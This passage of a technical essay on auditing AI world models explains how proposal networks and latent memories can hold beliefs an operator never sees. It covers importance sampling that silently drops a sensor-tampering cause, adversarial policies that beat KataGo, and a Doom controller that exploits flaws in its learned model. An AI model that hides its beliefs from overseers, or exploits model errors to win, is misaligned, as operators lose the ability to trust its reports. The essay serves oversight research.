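Recent versions use a discrete $z$, which limits how much it can hold. A code of 32 variables with 32 possible values each holds at most 160 bits. The memory $h$ consists of real numbers, and 600 of them at 32 bits each take up 19,200 bits. If designers named the variables in $z$ and displayed them to an operator, the operator would see only the smaller part of the state.

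*DreamerPro* (2021) gives the training objective as three terms. Two favor reconstructing the image and predicting the reward, and the third penalizes the model when the code $z$ differs from what $h$ alone would have predicted. The objective therefore penalizes new information when it enters through $z$, but not for staying in $h$ afterwards. Suppose someone opened the cabinet at 13:50 and closed it before 14:02. The 14:02 frame doesn't show this, so a code that described the frame perfectly would leave it out. The memory $h$ could still hold it, and any network that reads $h$ could use it.

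Probes can test whether such memories hold facts that nobody named. Most of the evidence comes from relatives of Dreamer. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes could read facts about a simulated world from the hidden state of a network trained to predict what comes next. Adding the probe's error to the training objective made these facts easier to read. It also slowed the drift in the network's predictions when it ran without new observations, though only in some situations. This is useful for facts on the designers' list, because it puts them where an auditor can read them, but it does not train the network to drop anything else.

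*LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a model that predicts its own abstract representations without reconstructing the image. On a simple navigation task, linear and more flexible probes could recover the physical state from this model's representations at least as well as from those of a rival, PLDM, but PLDM planned better. The paper concludes that missing information did not cause the gap in planning.

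*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) found a larger gap of this kind in variants of the same model, on a task of pushing a block into position. Linear probes recovered the true state almost equally well from four variants, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90 (1 is perfect). But the variants' success rates on the task ranged from 49% to 93%, so the probe scores were poor predictors of performance.

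Flexible probes also need a control, because a powerful enough probe can score well by learning regularities in the answers. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains a second probe of the same design on shuffled answers and expresses every error as a percentage of that probe's error. A result near 100% means the model's representation contributed nothing.

All of these studies used a simulator, which records every position and angle exactly, so the investigators could test for each one. A chemical plant has no such record, so an auditor there can only probe for facts that someone has thought of and labelled. These would not include the position of the cabinet door unless someone already suspected that it mattered.

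## How a proposal network decides which explanations are considered

If any two of the plant's four hundred bearings and seals can fail together, the monitor has about 80,000 pairs of faults to consider. Checking one pair might require a long simulation of the plant, in which case the monitor has time for only a few hundred checks per alarm. The proposal network chooses which pairs to check. An explanation it never proposes gets a probability of zero, however well it fits the evidence.

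### Drawing and weighting hypotheses

Importance sampling is a standard way to combine a proposal network with an explicit model. The network looks at the evidence $x$ and assigns each hypothesis $h$ a probability $q(h\mid x)$, which is the chance that a single random draw picks it. The system makes $N$ draws, with repeats allowed, and the explicit model weights each one:

$$w_i=\frac{P(h_i)\,P(x\mid h_i)}{q(h_i\mid x)}$$

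The top of the fraction is the prior times the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the network's favourites, so that a hypothesis it draws ten times too often counts for a tenth as much per draw. The system then normalises, reporting for each hypothesis its share of the total weight:

$$\hat P(h\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,h_i=h}w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j}$$

With enough draws, the network's proposal probabilities cancel out. A hypothesis $h$ is drawn about $N\,q(h\mid x)$ times and adds the weight above each time, so its total weight is about $N\,P(h)\,P(x\mid h)$. This total doesn't depend on $q$, and normalising it gives the posterior. For this to work, $q$ must be above zero for every hypothesis that the posterior supports, and $N$ must be large enough for the approximations to be accurate. A few hundred draws are often not enough.

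### A cause that never comes up

As a simplified example, suppose a new alarm has three possible causes and the monitor cannot try them all. The exact posterior would be 50% for a pump fault, 30% for a valve leak and 20% for tampering, but the proposal network draws the pump fault 60% of the time, the valve leak 39.9% and tampering 0.1%.

| Cause | Exact posterior | Chance per draw | Weight per draw | Report if 100 draws miss tampering | Report if one draw hits it |
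|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fault | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 62.5% | about 18% |
| Valve leak | 30% | 39.9% | 0.75 | 37.5% | about 11% |
| Sensor tampering | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 0% | about 72% |

The chance that 100 draws all miss tampering is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. The operator then sees 62.5% for the pump and 37.5% for the valve. The ratio between the two is correct and they add to 100%, so the operator can't tell from the screen that a third cause should have a fifth of the probability. In most of the remaining runs, a single draw hits tampering, and its large weight raises the reported probability of tampering to about 72%. With 100 draws, the monitor never reports a probability of tampering close to the correct 20%.

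The knowledge is still in the explicit model. If the operator asks it to evaluate tampering, it multiplies one prior by one likelihood and gets the answer at once, but a problem arises when nobody thinks to request that evaluation.

The usual warning signs also fail. Engineers often compute an effective sample size, which drops when a few draws carry most of the weight. In the run that misses tampering, every weight is either 0.83 or 0.75, so the effective sample size is 99.8 out of 100. Another common check estimates the variance of the result from the same draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a run will probably pass this check within a fixed number of draws that doesn't depend on the problem, even though some problems need arbitrarily many.

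Chatterjee and Diaconis propose instead to check the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over many runs. In the run that misses tampering, this share is 0.0104, almost the lowest value possible with 100 draws. The average over many runs would be about 0.08, because in the occasional run that draws tampering, that draw has most of the total weight. But 500 runs require 50,000 draws, and tampering would come up about fifty times in that many draws anyway. They also give a counterexample in which one option out of $N$ has about half of the true probability, while the proposal draws all $N$ equally often. Until that option is drawn, the weights are all equal and the check gives its best possible result.

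### How many draws are enough

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the same arithmetic in general form. If each draw hits an event with probability $q$, then $n$ draws all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$, in which case the estimate of its probability is exactly zero. A reliable estimate therefore requires the expected number of hits, $nq$, to grow without limit; a single hit is not enough, as the plant example shows.

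| Draws | Chance of missing tampering | Reported probability in at least two-thirds of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0% to 20% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 15% to 25% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 18% to 22% |

For large systems, Chatterjee and Diaconis express the number of draws through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the posterior:

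$$D=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(h\mid x)}{q(h\mid x)}$$

They show that about $e^{D-O(s)}$ draws are necessary and about $e^{D+O(s)}$ are sufficient, where $s$ is the typical amount by which the logarithm varies across hypotheses drawn from the posterior. The formula is informative when $s$ is small compared with $D$, as it often is in models with many variables. It is uninformative for three causes, because $s$ is then larger than $D$.

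The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the divergence, so small differences between networks can have large effects. Each additional unit of divergence multiplies the required draws by 2.7, and ten additional units multiply them by 22,000. The number of hypotheses matters much less. For example, a grid of 100 by 100 squares has about $10^{59}$ paths between opposite corners that go only up and right. Chatterjee and Diaconis find that with a crude proposal, which flips a coin at each step until the path reaches an edge, the number of draws needed grows only with the square root of the grid's side.

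They also prove that, with far fewer draws than necessary, the normalised estimate will very probably assign a total of 100% to the hypotheses that the proposal doesn't badly neglect, even if their true combined probability is small. The three-cause example is therefore a mild case, since the neglected part is only a fifth.

Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that closes the gap between the two bounds. Roughly, the estimate becomes reliable when a hypothesis drawn from the true target would carry a vanishing share of the total weight. In the plant example, a cause with a fifth of the posterior has a weight of 200 per draw, while a hundred draws have an expected total weight of 100, so a hundred draws are too few.

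### What the network learned from

The proposal network's training determines what it is likely to neglect, and whether it can hold a hidden belief about the world at all.

In one method, the network learns only from the explicit model. Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, run a probabilistic program forward to produce an endless stream of invented cases, each with known causes. The network learns to recover the causes from the observations by minimising

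$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{P(h,x)}\big[-\log q(h\mid x)\big]$$

This objective strongly discourages omission, because the penalty grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero for a cause that produced the data. The standard objective in variational inference, which Ritchie and colleagues use to train their guide programs, measures the divergence in the other direction and penalizes omission far less. In the three-cause example, a guide that gave tampering zero probability and kept the other two causes in the right proportion would have a divergence of only $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22. A designer who worries about missing explanations should prefer the first objective, although its average still gives little weight to causes that the model rarely generates.

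A network trained from scratch on cases generated by the world model learns nothing about the world that the model doesn't already contain. It may learn shortcuts to conclusions that would take hours to compute with the model. But if the model doesn't include cabinet doors, the cases won't either, so the network can't learn from them that people who tamper with sensors leave cabinet doors open.

A proposal network also reproduces the model's mistakes. Le and colleagues tested their method on Captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from bots. They wrote programs to generate Captchas in each style and trained the networks on about 16 million of these images per style. The networks correctly read between 91% and 99.9% of new images from the same programs, but at first fewer than 10% of real images from Wikipedia and Facebook. After the researchers adjusted the programs,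 including their priors for font size and image noise, the rates rose to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook. Le and colleagues call this danger "overfitting to the model" and advise that a model that is too broad is better than one that is too narrow.

Other proposal networks get knowledge from outside the model. One trained on the plant's own alarm records, with raw video as input, could learn what an open door means. Ritchie and colleagues' system can train the guide and the model's parameters together on real observations, so some of what is learned from them ends up in the explicit model. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) trained an inference network on how people behaved in real disasters, using representations from a language model, so the network can draw on whatever the language model learned from text. Designers could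 also reward a proposal network for results, such as how quickly staff close an incident, and it might then learn to leave out explanations that slow staff down.

When importance sampling corrects for the network's bias, it also removes such outside knowledge from the result. Suppose the network's input shows an open door, and the network draws tampering 60% of the time. The explicit model has no variable for doors and gives tampering a posterior of 6%. Dividing by $q$ cancels the excess, so with many draws the monitor reports 6%, and the system has a hidden belief about tampering.

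This hidden belief is unusually easy to find because the network outputs its probabilities directly. An auditor can log $q(h\mid x)$ beside the stated belief and look for large gaps that persist over many alarms. If the network learned only from cases generated by the model, a gap points to poor training or too few draws. If it learned from real data, the gap may mean that the network has learned something the model cannot represent. Past alarms with known causes can help determine whether it has.

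### A rough proposal can be good enough

None of this requires the network to be accurate. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) describes a grid world in which an agent, Alice, wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other, which gives her 45 possible goals. A second agent, Bob, tries to help or hinder her without being told her goal. An observer has to infer Bob's intention, which depends on what Bob can infer about Alice. Exact inference evaluates all 90 combinations of her goal and his intention.

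The network that proposes Alice's goal was only about 17% accurate, but with six proposals the observer was nearly as accurate as exact inference. It did much worse with six proposals drawn with equal probability from all the goals. The evaluator can discard wrong goals, so the network only has to include the right one among its proposals. The difference is plausible because, if each proposal had a 17% chance of being right, six would include the right goal about two times in three, compared with one in eight for the equal-probability draws.

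However, accuracy stopped improving after about six proposals, while the probabilities kept getting closer to those from exact inference. Jha and colleagues suggest that extra proposals let the system find alternative goals that explain the behaviour equally well. Someone who checked only whether the top answer was right would therefore have stopped adding proposals too soon, while plausible alternatives were still missing. The experiment also provides little evidence about rare hypotheses, because it measured average performance on goals from a simulator.

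### Language models as hypothesis proposers

A network with a fixed list of outputs can propose only the causes its designers listed. A language model has a large advantage when nobody knows which causes to list, because it can propose any explanation that fits in a sentence.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij et al., 2024) tested this on a version of Zendo, a game in which players work out a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks. The player sees one arrangement that follows the rule, tries seven more, and then judges whether eight new ones follow it. GPT-4 Turbo proposed rules in English, and GPT-3.5 translated each rule into code that could check whether an arrangement followed it. A Monte Carlo algorithm kept a small pool of rules, weighted them by how well they explained the results so far, and used the language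 model to revise the worst ones.

The full system scored 6.55 out of 8, compared with 5.26 for people and 4.60 for a language model playing directly. Most of the gain over the language model alone came from the probabilistic components around it. Using English also let the system consider rules such as "the majority of blocks is red", which an earlier formal language designed for Zendo could not express. People and the system both learned that rule 30% to 40% of the time. But the rules in these tests were mostly simple, and the system never proposed that unseen objects existed, which a plant investigator has to do all the time.

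Dividing by $q$ can be awkward here, because some commercial language models do not reveal how probable a given proposal was. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, therefore removed duplicate proposals and weighted the rest by prior times likelihood alone. For a list $S$ of distinct hypotheses, this gives

$$P_S(h\mid x)=\frac{P(h)\,P(x\mid h)}{\sum_{h'\in S}P(h')\,P(x\mid h')}$$

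Ellis presents this as a heuristic, but it is often better than importance sampling for separate hypotheses that the model can evaluate exactly. In the plant example, a single draw of tampering would give the correct 20% instead of 72%. A list without tampering would still give 62.5% and 37.5%. The network's preferences now affect the result only by determining which hypotheses are on the list, so every reported probability is implicitly conditional on the list containing the truth.

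Language models tend to list only a few of the possible explanations. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on puzzles with many correct answers, such as finding every causal diagram that fits a set of experiments. A program had already listed all the answers, so the researchers could measure how many of each model's suggestions were valid and how much of the full set it found. As the set grew, models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often still gave mostly valid suggestions but found a smaller share of the answers. They kept repeating certain answers, including on real genetic data with more than 100 valid hypotheses. Reasoning models generally did better.

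More sampling helps so little because a few hypotheses receive most of the draws. If $K$ hypotheses receive a share $\alpha$ of the draws, the expected number of different valid hypotheses in $N$ draws is at most $K+N(1-\alpha)$. When ten hypotheses receive 99.9% of the draws, a hundred draws yield at most 10.1 different valid hypotheses on average. Newer models may spread probability more evenly across hypotheses, but the bound applies to anything that samples from a peaked distribution.

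*HypoSpace* counts every valid answer equally, so a network that concentrated on the few explanations with most of the posterior probability would score badly on it, even though importance sampling would work well with such a network. The results are therefore strong evidence of a problem when there are many comparable explanations, but weaker evidence when a few stand out. Scientist AI's Explainer, which has to suggest explanatory statements in language, would be vulnerable to the same problem.

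If a language model both proposes explanations and estimates their probabilities, the two steps are no longer independent. Chen, Cova and colleagues describe an earlier system, AutoToM, that uses language models to generate hypotheses about what a person believes and to estimate their posterior probabilities. Such a model may also assign too low a probability to hypotheses it rarely suggests, so asking about one directly is less of a safeguard than it would be if a separate explicit model estimated the probabilities.

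### World models written as code

A language model can also write the explicit model itself. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Murphy and colleagues (2025) give a language model the rules of a game in ordinary language, together with records of play. The language model writes a Python program, called a code world model, that lists the legal moves, works out the result of each move and detects the end of the game. A conventional search algorithm then uses this program to plan. The researchers tested the method on ten games, four of them invented for the paper.

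In five of these games, some information is hidden from players, such as an opponent's cards. For these games, the language model also writes a function that guesses the hidden state. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) specifies such a function, which takes a player's observations and samples a complete game history consistent with them. The function is a proposal mechanism written as code. If a bug stops it from ever dealing the opponent two aces, the search will never account for that hand, even if the program's rules allow it.

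Omission can also happen earlier, if the language model leaves a rule out of the program. More sampling can't help then, because the explicit model is wrong. The usual safeguard is to check the program's predictions on randomly played games. Using games with rare rules, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) concludes that a program can pass this check and still be inadequate for good play. For example, if a rule matters in one random position out of 10,000, a test on 1,000 positions misses it about 90% of the time. A skilled opponent, unlike a random player, can steer the game to that position.

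Code has the advantage that people can read it. An auditor with the rule book can read the program and notice that a rule is missing, which is much harder with a neural network. A chemical plant has no complete rule book, so an auditor there can check the program only against what engineers already know.

### People consider short lists too

Psychologists have proposed that human reasoning has the same structure. In *Where Do Hypotheses Come From?* (2017), Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman argue that people approximate Bayesian inference by generating a small sample of hypotheses and judging among those. This can explain why the wording of a question changes people's answers. On this account, examples in a question change which hypotheses come to mind, so people judge a broad category more probable when the question lists typical examples of it and less probable when it lists unlikely ones.

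In the Zendo experiments, Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared their system's accuracy with that of human players while varying how often it could call the language model. The match was poor with very few calls, improved with more, and worsened again when the system could make many calls. They think people track a few hypotheses and revise them as evidence arrives. An operator's review is therefore not a complete check on the monitor's list of causes, because seeing "pump" and "valve" on the screen may well make her less likely to think of tampering.

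### Getting missing explanations onto the list

The simplest remedy is to mix the network's proposals with broader ones, an idea that Chatterjee and Diaconis credit to Hesterberg in one of its forms. The system draws from the network most of the time and from a broad distribution $b$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$:

$$q_{\text{mix}}(h\mid x)=(1-\varepsilon)\,q(h\mid x)+\varepsilon\,b(h)$$

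The weights must then use $q_{\text{mix}}$ in place of $q$. If one draw in ten picks evenly among the three causes, the chance of drawing tampering rises from 0.1% to 3.4%. A hundred draws then miss tampering about 3% of the time, and the weight of each tampering draw falls from 200 to about 6.

Picking evenly works less well when there are 80,000 pairs of faults, because a hundred draws will almost certainly miss any particular pair. The model's own prior is then a better broad distribution, and it also limits every weight to at most $P(x\mid h)/\varepsilon$. But if tampering has a prior of 5%, taking one draw in ten from the prior still leaves about a 55% chance of missing it in a hundred draws. On every alarm, designers should therefore have the system evaluate the causes that would be serious if true, instead of leaving this to chance. The *HypoSpace* experiments recovered some of the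 answers that language models had missed by using a related approach, stratified decoding, which spreads the sampling over different parts of the hypothesis space.

A second proposal network helps to the extent that it misses different explanations from the first. Three copies of the plant's network making a hundred draws each are no better than one copy making three hundred, and would still miss tampering 74% of the time. A different network that draws tampering 5% of the time would miss it in 0.6% of runs of a hundred draws. Language models trained on similar text probably miss many of the same explanations, so a better second source may be something quite different, such as a checklist written by the plant's safety engineers. When one source keeps proposing a cause that the other never does, the auditor also has a specific omission to investigate.

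The system can also include "none of these" as a hypothesis. Suppose the priors are again 60% for the pump, 35% for the valve and 5% for tampering, and only the pump and the valve make the list. The model then assigns a prior of 5% to "none of these". To update this figure, it needs the likelihood of the evidence under "none of these", which nobody can calculate without specifying the other cause. If the designers use the average likelihood of the two listed causes, the monitor reports about 59% for the pump, 36% for the valve and 5% for neither. Reporting this 5% is more honest than reporting only 62.5% and 37.5% for the listed causes. But it is still far below the correct 20% for tampering, which would explain the evidence almost five times as well as either listed cause.

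Designers can do better by giving "none of these" a low, broad likelihood that spreads over many possible observations. Its posterior probability then falls when a listed cause predicts the evidence well and rises when every listed cause predicts it badly. If that probability is high, the monitor can draw more proposals or ask the engineers for ideas. The monitor gets no such prompt when a wrong explanation fits reasonably well, which is what someone tampering with a sensor would try to arrange.

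## What planning programs know beyond their explicit model

In a chess or Go program, the explicit model is the rules of the game. The rules determine the exact result of every legal move but not which moves are good, so the program's networks have to learn that. Board games offer the clearest evidence about hidden beliefs because the explicit model has no errors or missing variables.

In principle, every fact about good play follows from the rules of the game. No computer can derive all of these facts, but the networks have learned some of them from millions of games.

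### How AlphaZero-type search chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero combines the rules of the game with two learned parts. The policy network assigns each legal move a probability, which makes it a proposal network. The value network estimates who will win from a position, which is part of the evaluator's function. The two are usually separate outputs, or "heads", of a single network.

The program chooses its move by Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many short simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position the search has not seen before. The value network scores that position, and the program averages the score into its estimate for every move on the path. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the rule for choosing the next move along the path, in the version used by AlphaZero's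 successor MuZero:

$$\arg\max_a\left[Q(z,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the average score of move $a$ in position $z$ so far, $N$ is how often the search has tried it, and $\pi$ is the policy network's probability for it. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of simulations. When the simulations end, the program typically plays the move it tried most often. During training, the policy network learns to predict how often the search tries each move, and the value network learns to predict the final result, so the networks gradually learn what the search finds.

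Importance sampling divides out the proposal network's preferences, but this formula does not, so the search takes longer to try a move if the policy network gives it a low probability. Suppose there are two legal moves. The favourite has a steady score of 0.4 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), and the search treats the other move as a draw until it has tried it. If the policy network gives the second move 10%, the search first tries it after about 25 simulations. At 1% it takes about 1,100 simulations, and at 0.1% about 34,000. A search with a budget of 10,000 simulations would never try the move at 0.1%, even if it won the game immediately.

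This narrowing also makes the design efficient. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it played against.

### Future moves inside Leela's policy network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built on AlphaZero's design. Its policy network outputs probabilities for the next move only. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network also represents later moves. They studied the policy network without search. It still plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

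"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela on 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker version of it did not. Each puzzle has one winning line. Each side's turn counts as a move, so the third move in the line is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer worked, and copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run. In layer 10 of 15, doing this for the third move's destination square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the first move's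 destination and the square that differed between the two boards, averaged 0.55.

A probe could also read the third move's destination from the activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what Leela had learned. One attention head (a component that passes information between squares) often carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Deleting that single connection reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

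These results pass the probe and intervention tests for a hidden belief. Leela has information about how the game will continue and uses it, but outputs only the first move. The evidence comes only from difficult positions that Leela solves, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) used 609 puzzles with two good lines and found that disturbing the squares involved in one line often made Leela switch to the other. He also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. The effects varied a lot with the type of position, so Leela probably has a set of specialised mechanisms rather than one general search procedure.

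### Solutions that the network drops

A policy network can also compute the right move and then output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a method called the logit lens to see, for each layer, what Leela would play if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Using nearly the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

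The tests for look-ahead gave much the same pattern on forgotten puzzles as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. This suggests that luck doesn't explain all the correct answers in the forgotten puzzles, though some will turn up by chance when every layer is read. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the last step of the last layer.

Most of the forgotten solutions were sacrifices, and Leela usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they shifted the activations in layer 13 in a direction that made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, far more than would be expected from random shifts. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 it had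 previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. They ran the causal tests on only one network, and their measures of "safety" came from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation, so the exact mechanism is still unclear.

In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after Leela's choice. The search can therefore correct the mistake once it tries the winning move, and the full engine did find these solutions with enough simulations. But it needed more simulations than it would have with a policy taken from the second-last layer.

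An auditor who logs only a proposal network's output probabilities would miss this kind of hidden belief. In one forgotten checkmate, the winning move's output probability was only 5.8%.

### The blind spot in Go

A player captures a group of stones in Go by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, could lose a huge group this way without detecting the danger. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

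The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often reverses only one move before the capture. The adversary itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games.

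KataGo misses the capture even though it has the exact rules and searches thousands of positions per move. The search uses the rules to work out which positions can arise, but relies on the value network to estimate who is winning in them. If the network is wrong about every position in which the ring still stands, averaging thousands of its estimates doesn't help. The rules correct the mistake only when a simulation reaches the capture itself. This would explain why more search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

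Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new adversaries against each. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to the program's training games. For the second, the researchers had an adversary and a defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the architecture caused the weakness.

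| Program under attack | Search per move (visits) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did work against the adversaries they had trained on. The final defender from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to earlier adversaries, but a slightly different ring still beat it. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, since a program that only plays itself may never learn to exploit the weakness. A second proposal network with a different architecture may therefore share the first one's weakness if it also trained by self-play.

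KataGo displays its 99% estimate on the screen, so this belief is not hidden. Its estimates may even be well calibrated over ordinary games, where such rings hardly ever appear, so its average record would not reveal the error.

### What MuZero's learned model gets right

MuZero searches using a model it learns rather than rules it is given. The model turns a position into a vector of numbers and predicts how each action changes that vector. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training never compares the predicted next state with the real one. The model only has to predict the reward, the value of the position and the policy correctly, so it can be wrong about most of the world and still score well in training.

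A model like this is called value-equivalent if it gives the correct value for every policy in some set, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The larger the set, the more accurate the model has to be. He and colleagues tested how large the set was for MuZero in practice. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards $r$ that the real environment gave with the rewards $u$ that the model predicted:

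$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_{t}^{k}\right|$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. The error for a whole policy is the absolute value of the average difference across the action sequences the policy would produce.

The model's predictions got worse the more the tested policy differed from the one that collected MuZero's training data. They were generally too inaccurate to evaluate unfamiliar policies, which limits how much MuZero can improve by planning. Planning still helped these agents substantially throughout training, but He and colleagues note that some of the gain may come from the value network, which scores the end of each simulated path.

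One study found that MuZero's policy network partly compensates for the weak model by directing the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. In effect, the policy network contains information about where the model is reliable, which the model itself lacks. This complicates the advice to mix a network's proposals with broader ones. Broader proposals only slow the search when the program has exact rules, but with a learned model they lead it to states where the predictions are poor.

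### Exploiting the model's errors

In an early experiment described in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one network to compress images from the video game Doom and another to predict how the compressed images would change. They then trained a very small controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside this learned model of the game, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived.

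One agent survived for about 900 time steps inside the model. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the researchers also found a controller that had learned to make approaching fireballs go out, which the real game does not allow. The controller was winning by exploiting a flaw in the model.

Training for a high score tends to find such flaws even if the model's errors are random. Suppose a hundred plans are equally good, and the model's scores for them have normally distributed errors, typically 10 points in either direction. The plan with the highest score will look about 25 points better than it is. With a thousand plans, the gap grows to about 32 points. A stronger optimiser therefore needs a more accurate model, and a plan verified against a model can still fail in the world.

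Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. A trick that relies on one precise error then works less reliably. In a later paper on the same experiment, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they report that agents that did well at higher temperatures generally also did better in the real game. However, the added randomness makes the simulated game harder than the real one and does not correct the error.

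### When competence requires a world model

The experiments so far each concern a particular program. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, and that anyone who can query the agent can recover that model from its choices.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities for moving between them. The agent sees the full current state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at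 least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Suppose pressing a reset button frees a stuck valve with unknown probability. An auditor could ask the agent to press the button 100 times, committing beforehand to free the valve either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent picks the likelier option. The auditor then varies the threshold of 30 until the agent's choice flips, which reveals roughly how often the button works.

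If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat P$ the recovered estimate, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An agent that can handle goals with 101 steps at $\delta=0.1$ must therefore have learned the probability of a 50% transition to within about 7.5 percentage points. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, such as tampering at the chemical plant. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the possible error is about 1.5 points, so the agent might not have learned that the transition is possible. Reducing this error to 0.15 points would require an agent that can handle goals with about 10,000 steps.

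Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This means that in a system with an explicit world model, a sufficiently capable proposal network contains a second one, whether or not the designers wanted it. If the network learned from real data, its model may be better than the explicit one. An auditor could in principle recover it from the network's choices, without access to its activations, and look for places where the two models differ. But the theorem applies to the network itself only if the network is competent on its own. If it succeeds only with the help of a search through the explicit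 model, the theorem applies to the whole system, and the world model it guarantees could be the explicit one.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. A proposal network that only ranks likely causes of an alarm may be closer to this case than to a general agent. The theorem also doesn't cover agents with a single narrow goal. Leela's policy network, for example, has only learned to win at chess, so researchers had to experiment on its activations to find evidence that it looks ahead.

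The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, only that its choices contain the information. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of their environment, which brings it closer to a real plant. As with probes, though, the auditor can recover only facts she has thought to name, here through the goals she sets.

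## How a query network shapes the evidence

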